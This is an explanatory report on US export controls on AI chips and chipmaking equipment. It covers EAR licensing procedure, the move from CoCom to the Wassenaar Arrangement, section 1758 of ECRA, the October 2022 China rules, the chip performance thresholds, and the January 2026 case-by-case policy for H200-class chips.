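# US Export Controls on Emerging Technologies and the Alignment of Allies on AI

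## How export controls work, and what the Wassenaar Arrangement is

An export control bars certain goods, software or know-how from leaving a country, or reaching certain users, without a government licence. Some controls cover weapons. Others cover dual-use items, such as lasers, machine tools and fast computer chips, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the dual-use controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These regulations rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a study for the US Congress, describes the act as the first to give the government permanent power over dual-use exports outside emergencies.

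The United States has gone further than any ally in applying these controls to emerging technologies. US export law uses this term for new technologies that the government identifies as essential to national security and not yet adequately controlled. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and in June 2026 it briefly controlled access to AI models. But companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make many of the controlled goods, so US controls are effective only to the extent that the governments there match them.

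### One shipment, from classification to licence

Suppose a US company wants to sell an etching machine, which carves circuit patterns into silicon wafers, to a chip factory in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a procedure for working out whether such a sale needs a licence. The company first confirms that the machine is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Nearly everything in the United States is, except items that another department controls, such as weapons. The foreign direct product rule extends the regulations to some goods made abroad with US technology.

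The exporter then classifies the item using the Commerce Control List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps. Each entry on the list has a technical description and a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number. In a code such as 3B001, the first digit gives the broad category (3 is electronics), the letter gives the kind of product (B is equipment for production and testing, D is software, E is technology) and the last three digits identify the entry. An exporter can get the code from the manufacturer, work it out from the list or ask BIS for a ruling, according to BIS's *Classify your item*. An item that matches no entry is classed as EAR99, and most EAR99 exports need no licence.

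The company then uses the code to look up China on a chart of countries, where a cross in the relevant box means that the item needs a licence for that destination. It also has to check the buyer against the government's lists of restricted parties and consider what the buyer will do with the machine, because a prohibited user or use can trigger a licence requirement for an item that would otherwise need none. If a licence is required, the company checks whether the sale qualifies for a licence exception, a standing permission for sales that meet set conditions. If it does not, the company must apply for a licence. Most US commercial exports do not require a licence application, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

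The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the chapter of the EAR on licensing, governs how license applications are reviewed. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, send it back or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial and must give reasons for a denial. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

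When the departments disagree, for example because the Commerce Department favours a sale and the Pentagon opposes it, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that dislikes the result can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President.

BIS must resolve a license application or refer it to the President within 90 days. A hard case can lawfully take much longer, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, while US officials check the buyer's identity and reliability, and while the US government seeks assurances from the buyer's government or consults other governments where an agreement requires it.

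If BIS intends to deny an application, it tells the company why and, where possible, what changes might get it approved. The company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the company then has 45 days to appeal. An approval covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application. A false statement in the application voids the approval from the day of issue, and BIS can revoke an approval without notice.

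Both basic types of control applied to the etching machine. A list-based control requires a licence for items that meet a written technical description. Exporters like these controls because an engineer can read the description and tell whether an item meets it, but someone has to write the description and keep it current. An end-use or end-user control depends on what an item is for or who will receive it, even if the item is on no list. Exporters often call such rules "catch-alls". They cover items that no official thought to list, but exporters can be less certain whether they apply, since many apply only when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, something about its customer. BIS can remove the doubt by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that it needs a licence for the transactions the letter specifies.

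### Know-how, software and deemed exports

Export law uses the word "technology" narrowly. Casey quotes J. Fred Bucy, a president of Texas Instruments who led a Pentagon study of the subject in the 1970s. Bucy defined technology as the specific know-how a firm needs to design and manufacture a product, as distinct from science or the product itself. A buyer who gets the technology behind an etching machine, rather than just one machine, may in time be able to make any number of them.

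Know-how is also much harder to monitor than physical goods. When a crate passes through a port, a customs officer can compare its contents with the declaration. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, also counts emails, conversations, video sessions and cloud downloads as exports. None of these passes through customs, and the sender keeps the original, so there is no missing stock to reveal the transfer. Software is hard to monitor for the same reasons.

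The law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. If the machine maker hires an Indian engineer on a work visa and shows her the design files, it needs a licence whenever it would need one to send those files to India. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), letting a foreign person look at equipment can count as a release if what they see reveals the technology. The rule also covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. It does not apply to US permanent residents or to certain other people protected by immigration law, such as refugees.

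An employer that wants such a licence files a separate application for each person, with a CV and a plan for keeping the licensed technology from other foreign persons not authorised to receive it. The employer then reports every year on the person's visa and job. The government depends far more heavily on what companies and universities choose to notice and record here than it does with shipments of physical goods.

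### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

A country's export licence requirements bind only those under its jurisdiction, so a buyer it refuses can try another country. This hardly mattered to the United States after the Second World War, because it was the leading supplier of many goods and the only supplier of some, but it mattered more as other economies recovered. By January 1950 the United States and eight Western European countries had agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and had set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to maintain the lists. CoCom eventually had 17 members, including most of NATO, Japan and Australia.

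CoCom had no treaty, and each member put the lists into its own law. Its existence was secret for the first few years, which according to Casey helped European governments whose voters might have objected. Its force came from how it treated exceptions. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell certain highly controlled goods to a communist country, so any member could block the sale. The other members noticed that the United States asked for the most exceptions and also cast the most vetoes.

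They also disagreed about the purpose. US officials often wanted a near-total embargo that would slow the Soviet economy, and the US had little trade left to lose, since its annual exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to under $10 million in 1952. The Europeans traded more with the East, and from the mid-1950s they successfully pressed for shorter lists, limited mostly to goods with a clear military purpose.

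After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of the allies saw CoCom as an obstacle to trade with Russia. CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to dissolve it, and it closed on 31 March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the suburb of The Hague where negotiators agreed on it, followed in July 1996 with 33 founding states, including Russia. Its members began applying the new control lists that November.

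The new body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had a different aim. Its founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), commits members to openness and responsibility in transfers of arms and dual-use goods, to prevent "destabilising accumulations". It also provides that the arrangement must not target any particular country or bloc or impede genuine civil trade. The text therefore gives members no mandate to hold back another country's technology industry as such.

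Wassenaar also dropped CoCom's veto over exports. Each licence decision is the "sole responsibility" of the member that takes it. Members tell one another about licences they have refused for exports to non-members, but a refusal by one does not oblige the others to refuse. If a member approves essentially the same sale that another has denied in the past three years, it must notify all members within 60 days. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, a US non-profit that works on weapons proliferation, describes the regime as a voluntary association with no formal means of enforcing compliance.

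Members do have to agree on the contents of two lists. The Munitions List has 22 main entries, from tanks and warships to ammunition. The List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies has nine categories, including electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, and lasers. Items in its annexes of sensitive and very sensitive goods and technologies carry heavier reporting duties. A plenary of all members, which normally meets each December in Vienna, decides by consensus, so any member can block a new entry. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members at the December 2025 meeting revised the entries on lasers and imaging sensors, among others, and dropped some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance.

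An agreed entry has no legal force until each government writes it into national law. The European Commission did not update the EU's list to match the 2025 decisions until September 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026).

The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 members. Its *About Us* page lists the United States, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye, South Africa, Mexico and Argentina, as well as Russia and Ukraine. India, the newest member, joined in December 2017.

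China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. A diplomatic source quoted in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) said that it had never applied, and admission would need the consent of all 42 members. China applied unsuccessfully in 2004 to join the regime for missile technology. It has borrowed from the Wassenaar lists for its own controls, while complaining that "certain countries" want to turn the existing regimes into a new CoCom. Taiwan, which matters a great deal for AI chips, is not a member either.

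Three other regimes work similarly for weapons of mass destruction: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime.

### Who supplies what AI needs

American companies, including Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, lead in the design of AI chips. US firms also sell the main design software. Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, where the research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced capacity. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. South Korean firms lead in making this memory. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung took 33% of worldwide revenue from it in the second quarter of 2026, behind its Korean rival SK hynix. Micron, an American firm, is the third large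 supplier.

All of these factories depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, short enough to print the finest features of current chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier. MacroPolo puts the price of one machine above $150 million and the time to build it at 18 months. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. A chipmaker can use them to print much finer features than a single exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and costs more. The Netherlands also leads in immersion DUV machines, though Nikon of Japan makes them too.

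In 2018 SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine from ASML. EUV equipment was on the Wassenaar list, so the export needed a Dutch licence. The US could have vetoed such a sale under CoCom's rules, but under Wassenaar's it could only try to persuade the Dutch government to block it. The US reportedly campaigned hard, and the machine never shipped.

### When one supplier's control denies a buyer

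Some export controls can serve their purpose even if buyers can get the goods elsewhere. In the 1970s the United States restricted sales of voice-print analysers to governments that imprisoned dissidents because it did not want American firms to take part in repression, even though other countries sold similar equipment. The controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines have a more demanding aim, which is to stop buyers from getting the technology or at least delay them, so their success depends partly on what other suppliers do.

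EUV machines have a single supplier, so there is only one government to convince. For immersion DUV machines, the Dutch and Japanese governments both have to act, because a buyer refused by one country can order from the other. For high-bandwidth memory, the US applied its own rules to a Korean manufacturer. Samsung shipped an estimated $1.4 billion of this memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI, before new US controls almost entirely closed that market. Those controls worked only because US law could reach a foreign manufacturer.

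An export control may fail even if every supplier country adopts it. A permitted buyer can pass goods on to a forbidden one. The forbidden buyer can also learn to make its own, and the control gives it a reason to try. A 2007 Defense Department study found that strict US controls on satellites had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to build space industries that competed with the American one, though some analysts dispute this. Anyone designing a control on AI therefore needs to judge whether, and how soon, the buyer could get an adequate substitute from another country, through a middleman or from its own factories.

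## Why the United States moved first

In October 2022 the United States imposed its controls on China before any ally had agreed to match them. Several things could explain why it went first. American companies were strong in chip design, design software and chipmaking equipment. Security officials had come to see China's progress in computing as a military threat, members of Congress were pressing for action, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have had more staff and expertise than its foreign counterparts. Congress had also passed a law in 2018 to control exports of emerging technologies, but BIS ended up using it for very little.

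### Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act

Most of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) made existing practice permanent, but section 1758 (50 U.S.C. 4817) was new. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), it came out of a wider reform of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof 2021), a staff paper for a congressional commission on China, traces both reforms to Chinese efforts to acquire US technology and to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of putting civilian research and industry to military use. When the government identifies and controls a technology under section 1758, certain foreign investors in companies that hold the technology must notify CFIUS.

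The section tells the President to lead a "regular, ongoing" process with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. Officials look for technologies that are essential to US national security and that older control lists do not already cover. They draw on public and classified information, on CFIUS's cases and on advisory committees, and they have to give the public a chance to comment. They must also take three factors into account:

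- how far other countries have developed the technology;
- what a control would do to its development in the United States;
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad.

For AI software, all three factors can count against a control. The first has existed in some form since 1969, when, according to Casey, Congress began requiring Presidents to consider whether a buyer could get the same goods elsewhere. On the second, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* that foreign nationals made up more than half of the top AI talent working in the United States, and that the largest group came from China. Under the deemed export rule, a broad control on AI know-how could force employers to seek licences for many of these people or lose them. On the third, they noted that anyone with an internet-connected device can send an algorithm abroad. However, the statute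 only requires officials to consider the factors. It does not assign them weights or require a control to satisfy all three.

Once the government has identified a technology, the Commerce Department must control its export. The department chooses how strict the controls are, but it must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. It can act quickly through interim controls, such as an "is informed" letter to a single company. The department does not have to require a licence when a company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers, or when it contributes to a technical standard.

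Under the act's multilateral clause, the Secretary of State "shall propose" that the relevant regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, add each identified technology to their lists. This fits a finding elsewhere in the act that multilateral controls are the most effective. If a regime has not added the technology within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible agency "may determine" whether national security warrants keeping the US control.

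That wording binds Washington only loosely. The US control does not lapse after three years, so a Wassenaar member that opposes a listing cannot simply wait for it to expire. The section also sets no date by which the agency head must decide, and the three years run from the proposal rather than from the start of the control. Rafaelof describes a duty to make the proposal within the following year, but the section's text contains no such deadline.

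### The 2018 consultation and what came of it

The Bureau of Industry and Security began in November 2018 by asking the public for help. *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed 14 broad categories: biotechnology, AI, navigation and timing, microprocessors, advanced computing, data analytics, quantum technology, logistics, 3D printing, robotics, brain-computer interfaces, hypersonics, advanced materials and surveillance. Its 11 examples of AI technologies included neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, "AI cloud technologies" and "AI chipsets".

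Most of these examples are whole fields of research. An engineer could not check a product against "natural language processing" the way she could check an etching machine against an entry on the Commerce Control List. BIS knew this and asked how to define an emerging technology, how to identify the specific technologies that mattered, how far along the United States and other countries were, and how mature a technology should be before the government controls it. It also promised to keep its existing exemption for fundamental research.

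Rafaelof counted 246 responses from companies, universities and others. While BIS was considering these responses, Leung and her co-authors wrote that they doubted controls on AI would achieve much. They thought the United States had a clear monopoly over few components of AI. Their main exception was the equipment and expertise for designing and producing AI processors, where a small number of democracies still had an advantage.

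The listings that followed were few and narrow. In January 2020 BIS put a temporary control on one kind of AI software for analysing satellite and aerial images, but never said it belonged to its emerging technologies list. In June 2020 it published what Rafaelof calls the first set of emerging technologies, 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons. These came from talks already under way in the multilateral regimes and seemed to have no direct connection with the 14 categories. Torres Trade Law's *BIS's New Approach to Identifying "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2022) gives a higher count of 37 technologies in four rules issued in 2019 and 2020, including some cryptographic algorithms and police surveillance software. Section 1758 also covers "foundational" technologies, but BIS had identified none by July 2022.

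Part of the trouble was that the expert committee meant to advise on the list did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020, 21 months after the act became law. Rafaelof concluded in 2021 that the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". The unfinished list also weakened investment screening, because CFIUS was relying on it to decide which deals companies had to report. Rafaelof cites an estimate by Georgetown University researchers that foreign investors put just over $17 billion into US AI start-ups in 2019 and 2020.

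When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed controls on four marine toxins in May 2022, it admitted that sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational", terms the act does not define, had sometimes delayed controls (*Commerce Control List*, 2022). The toxins were hard to sort because they occur in nature and are not new, but chemists had found new ways to make and purify them. BIS decided to stop sorting and to call technologies in both groups "Section 1758 technologies". Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the change a "blatant attempt to not live up to their responsibility".

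The toxins showed that the multilateral route can work. BIS proposed a US-only control in May 2022, but by January 2023 it was adding the toxins to its list under a rule that carried out decisions of the Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological weapons (Federal Register, *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings*, 2023). Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, credits the group's progress on such items to its membership, which includes neither Russia nor China (Wolf, *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, 2024). In April 2023 BIS proposed controlling another biological item, machines that make peptides automatically (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), but these biological controls did little to keep AI technology from China.

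### The turn to country-wide controls in October 2022

The change of direction came from the White House, and President Biden's national security adviser set it out in a speech on 16 September 2022 (Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". He also argued that the controls the United States and its allies had placed on Russia earlier that year showed that export controls could not only prevent transfers but also impose costs on an adversary and in time weaken its forces.

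BIS had already begun to restrict individual companies. Rhodium Group's *Running Target*, a chronology of the period, names the equipment makers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials among the firms affected. On 7 October BIS replaced this company-by-company approach with rules for the whole of China. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to any buyer there. They also needed one for certain chipmaking equipment and for items going to Chinese supercomputers or advanced chip factories. US citizens and companies needed one to support advanced chip production in China, even if the goods were not subject to US rules. BIS would deny most applications by default, but would decide case by case on those for factories in China owned by companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries.

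The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its official reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Existing US controls on support for weapons programmes generally applied only when an American knew that the work would contribute to a prohibited use. According to BIS, military-civil fusion made this hard to know, so instead of targeting only military buyers, it required a licence even when nobody could determine the precise use.

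BIS chose not to add the chipmaking equipment through section 1758 because that route would have required a period for public comment, and because of what it called the urgent need to counter China's actions. Instead, it put the equipment controls into force at once and invited comments afterwards. According to *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), BIS said it also wanted to avoid giving buyers time to stockpile.

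The allies had less say than section 1758 implies. BIS announced that it had "briefed and consulted" close allies (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). But Rogowsky, a trade economist, writes in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026) that the United States acted without their prior agreement and that this disrupted relations with them. BIS promised to replace its chip control with a multilateral one if a multilateral regime adopted the same control, but Russia's seat in the Wassenaar Arrangement made that unlikely.

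The officials' statements had two different aims. Most of the rule is about keeping chips out of weapons and surveillance systems, whereas Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead in the technology. BIS joined the two aims at a public briefing on 13 October, when it quoted his phrase to explain the new approach, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). The rule also describes China's ability to make such chips at home as contrary to US security interests. Wolf reads this as a decision that the capability is a threat in itself, whoever uses the chips. Allied governments found the wider aim much harder to adopt because their export control laws mostly follow the regimes' lists and purposes.

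### How well the explanations hold up

BIS bypassed Section 1758 when it issued the October 2022 controls, so that section cannot explain them. The rest of ECRA matters more because it lets BIS regulate exports, list dangerous users and uses, and issue final rules without first asking for comments. BIS still cites these general powers in its rules. It had already held them for four years by October 2022, so they explain how quickly it could act once it had decided to, but little about why it decided.

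The US position in the supply chain explains more, particularly why Washington targeted hardware. Wolf argues that US industry is so dominant in these sectors that unilateral controls almost always work in the short term. He adds that every chip in the world is made partly with equipment derived from US technology, which gives Washington legal leverage over foreign factories too. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) said that China could not produce advanced chips without technology from a small group of democracies. The October 2022 rule focused on the hardware that Leung and her co-authors had singled out three years earlier and left most AI software uncontrolled.

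A strong position in the supply chain does not by itself make a government act, though. The Netherlands had an even stronger position in EUV machines, yet it was the United States that campaigned to stop ASML's sale to SMIC. Washington's policy towards China set it apart, and this explanation also fits the timing best. The law and the American lead in chips were both in place well before 2022, while Sullivan rejected the sliding scale three weeks before the rule.

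Congress also pushed for tighter export controls, though not in the form BIS adopted. In November 2021 Senator Tom Cotton and nine other Republican senators urged the Commerce Secretary to speed up the section 1758 list, highlighting AI, quantum computing, semiconductors, biotechnology and autonomous systems. BIS never produced the list they wanted, but during congressional hearings in July 2022 it announced a review of its China policy, and it later presented the October rules as part of that review. Congressional pressure probably made inaction harder to defend, though it is difficult to say how much it contributed to a policy the White House wanted anyway.

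The size of the US bureaucracy is the weakest explanation for why the United States moved first. BIS has a division that studies emerging technologies full-time, including how mature they are and who else supplies them (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division*). Wolf wants the allies to expand their licensing, technical and enforcement staff substantially, which suggests he thinks they have too few people. But he also says that BIS lacks the resources to evaluate properly whether most of its controls work, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) urged the Commerce Department to improve its workforce planning. The agency's experience may help the United States run complicated controls, but it spent four years failing to complete the list that Congress had ordered.

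### Security, commercial advantage or bargaining

Many people in allied countries do not accept the official reasons. Wolf speaks regularly at export control conferences abroad, and in 2024 he reported that most attendees did not see how the China controls served security. One question was what 128-layer flash memory had to do with a nuclear weapon. Most suspected that Washington wanted to help American companies, and some thought it wanted leverage over China. These are one lawyer's impressions, but he drew them from a wide range of officials, researchers and businesspeople.

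Wolf's reply is the fullest version of the security argument. Older controls covered parts that went into a missile, such as a radiation-hardened chip. The newer ones start further back in the production chain. Engineers need a supercomputer to design a better missile, the supercomputer needs advanced chips, a factory needs special equipment to make the chips, and the equipment needs parts and skilled people to keep it running. Wolf describes this as controlling the thing to make the thing to make the thing. The argument is coherent and closely matches the 2022 rule, but each step back affects more civilian industry, and the argument sets no limit on how far back the controls should go.

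Sullivan's speech gives the commercial reading some support. He presented export controls alongside $52 billion of support for the US chip industry, and said that keeping the American lead in science and technology was both a domestic and a security issue. The reading is less convincing about who benefits from the controls. American firms lose sales in China, and Wolf met people abroad who quietly welcomed the controls because their own countries' companies stood to gain. He also argues that a control meant only to help US industry would backfire, because no ally would join it and customers would switch to products with no American content. Wolf is a lawyer for many US companies and so is not neutral, but the incentives he describes are real. The record fits a government that wanted to protect a national lead in technology and accepted that some of its leading companies would lose business.

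Bargaining explains much of US policy in 2025 and 2026 but little of it in 2022, when officials justified the controls by military risk and the need for a technological lead. In May 2025 BIS began to require licences for chip-design software going to China, and in July it withdrew the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. Rogowsky reports that in August BIS approved the sale to China of two AI chips, one from Nvidia and one from AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. That payment does not reduce the military risk officials cited in 2022.

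The Affiliates Rule followed a similar path. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in September 2025 to extend its restrictions on listed companies to any firm they own at least half of. That November, it suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, and its background section gives the dates but no reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the extension with the truce between the two governments. On the day the US extension took effect, China announced that it would continue suspending its own export controls on 16 American entities for two more months, and said that this carried out the results of the two governments' latest trade talks (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)).

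The United States may have adopted the original controls for security reasons, even if a later administration found that the other side would make concessions to have them lifted. Whether the controls began as a security measure or a bargaining ploy may matter little to an ally, since either way the control it has been asked to match could disappear in a trade deal.

### Whether "leadership" is the right word

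The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) called the United States one of the first countries to regulate AI with export controls. Its main evidence was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule within months.

Until then the policy had been fairly steady. Wolf said in May 2024 that its objectives had been relatively coherent and stable since the autumn of 2022, and the revisions of those years mostly closed gaps. The later reversals include those on design software, licensed chips and the Affiliates Rule, an easing of chip controls in January 2026, and the brief control on access to AI models that June. In November 2026 BIS tightened controls again. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),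 it restored earlier licence requirements for AI chips going to several groups of countries, added requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and restricted the chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The United States acted first, and Japan and the Netherlands followed with controls on chipmaking equipment in the summer of 2023. But when Wolf testified a year later, no other country had matched the US controls on unlisted goods for advanced chip production in China, on dealings with the Chinese companies that BIS lists, or on services to Chinese chip factories. To join those controls, a Dutch or Japanese minister would have to tell a company to give up Chinese customers, and would have to consider whether the US government might license an American competitor to serve them the following year.

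## Setting limits on AI chips and rented computing power

An ally that wants to match the US chip controls can copy the technical description almost word for word, but the other parts are harder to copy. Since November 2023 the US rules have also depended on where a buyer's parent company is headquartered, and since November 2026 on who rents the chips once a data centre has installed them. Washington made most of these changes after companies found ways around the previous rule.

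### How the United States rates a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). AI chips spend most of their time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each result to a running total. The rating counts one such step as two operations and then multiplies by the length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (length of each number in bits)

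Manufacturers usually count two operations per step in the speeds they advertise, so an exporter can calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised speed by the number of bits. A typical AI chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so both formats give roughly the same TPP. If they differ, the highest figure counts. Advertised speeds often include a boost that some chips get from skipping zeros, which the exporter must leave out.

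The main entry for AI chips on the Commerce Control List is 3A090.a. It covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92 (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors. A companion entry, 3A090.b, covers weaker data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

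Nvidia's published specifications give these results for three of its chips:

| | A100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 148 | 989 |
| TPP (speed × 16) | 4,992 | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Silicon area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 2,039 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Link speed to other chips (GB per second) | 600 | 900 | 900 |
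| Reaches the 4,800 threshold? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Under both limits in the January 2026 rule (TPP 21,000, bandwidth 6,500)? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, is only 4% above the 4,800 threshold. The H200 scores more than three times the threshold, and the H20 scores about half of it.

### Why the link-speed test lasted only a year

Under the October 2022 test, a chip needed a licence if it reached the equivalent of 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made engineering sense because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly swap intermediate results, so slow links leave them idle. A limit on link speed could therefore hinder the training of large models without affecting many other uses.

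The A100's links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but links of 400 gigabytes per second. It later did the same with the H100, which has the H200's computing power but less memory, and called the version with slower links the H800. Engineers could make up for much of the loss by organising the work so the chips exchanged less data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which came out in December 2024 and performed close to the best American models of the time.

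In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition so that computing power alone could trigger the licence requirement, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. BIS also added the density test to stop buyers from replacing each large chip with several small ones. If a manufacturer cut the H200's design into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,956, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a licence. To escape both tests, the manufacturer would have to keep each chip's TPP below 1,600, and the customer would then need at least ten chips, wired together, to replace one H200.

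Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It kept the H200's full area of silicon but switched off most of the computing units, which lowered both the TPP and the density. The H20's TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 were just below the companion entry's thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. Nvidia also made a slower version of a gaming card, the RTX 4090, for China, reducing its TPP from about 5,300 to about 4,700.

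A limit may still be working even when a company designs a chip just below it. The H20 has only 15% of the H200's computing power for training, but 83% of its memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure. When a trained model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again and again, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 was therefore much more useful for running models than one would expect from its TPP.

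In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Such a notice can quickly close a gap in the control list, but it applies only to the company that receives it, and allies cannot copy it as easily as a published threshold.

### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

Unlike the 4,800 threshold, the new limits of January 2026 mark which chips get more lenient treatment. Chips below them still need a licence for China, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, in the Federal Register (2026), applies this policy to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, and gives the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

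The H200 is well inside both limits, while the MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, only just qualifies. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000. BIS appears to have chosen the products first and then set the limits to fit them, and it gave no military or technical reason for the TPP limit of 21,000.

To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify several things and supply evidence for them:

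- Exports of the chip to China and Macau will amount to no more than half the computing power that US customers have received from the same model since its launch.
- The exports will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for the United States.
- The buyer is not a military, intelligence or weapons user or a restricted party, and will not give such users remote access.
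- The buyer will screen its own customers, and the exporter will list any remote users in, or with headquarters in, eight places that include China, Russia and Iran.
- Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory based in the United States will test it there, which it may do by sampling.

The chip model must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Together with the cap of 50% of American sales, this discourages manufacturers from designing a chip for China just below the limits, because the cap for a chip with no American customers would be zero.

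After the chips arrive, however, the conditions depend on the Chinese buyer. The buyer gives the exporter the description of the screening procedures and the list of remote users, and a laboratory in the United States cannot tell who will log in to a data centre in Shenzhen. The cap also grows with American sales. If US customers have bought two million of a model, China can buy up to one million.

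The case-by-case route applies only to exports from the United States. Sales of the same chip to China from another country still face a presumption of denial. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) links this to a 25% duty on advanced chips that enter the United States and then go to customers abroad. President Trump imposed the duty on the day the rule took effect. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China would first go to the United States, where the importer would pay the duty and a laboratory would check the chip. In December 2025, Trump had announced that he would allow H200 sales in exchange for 25% of the revenue.

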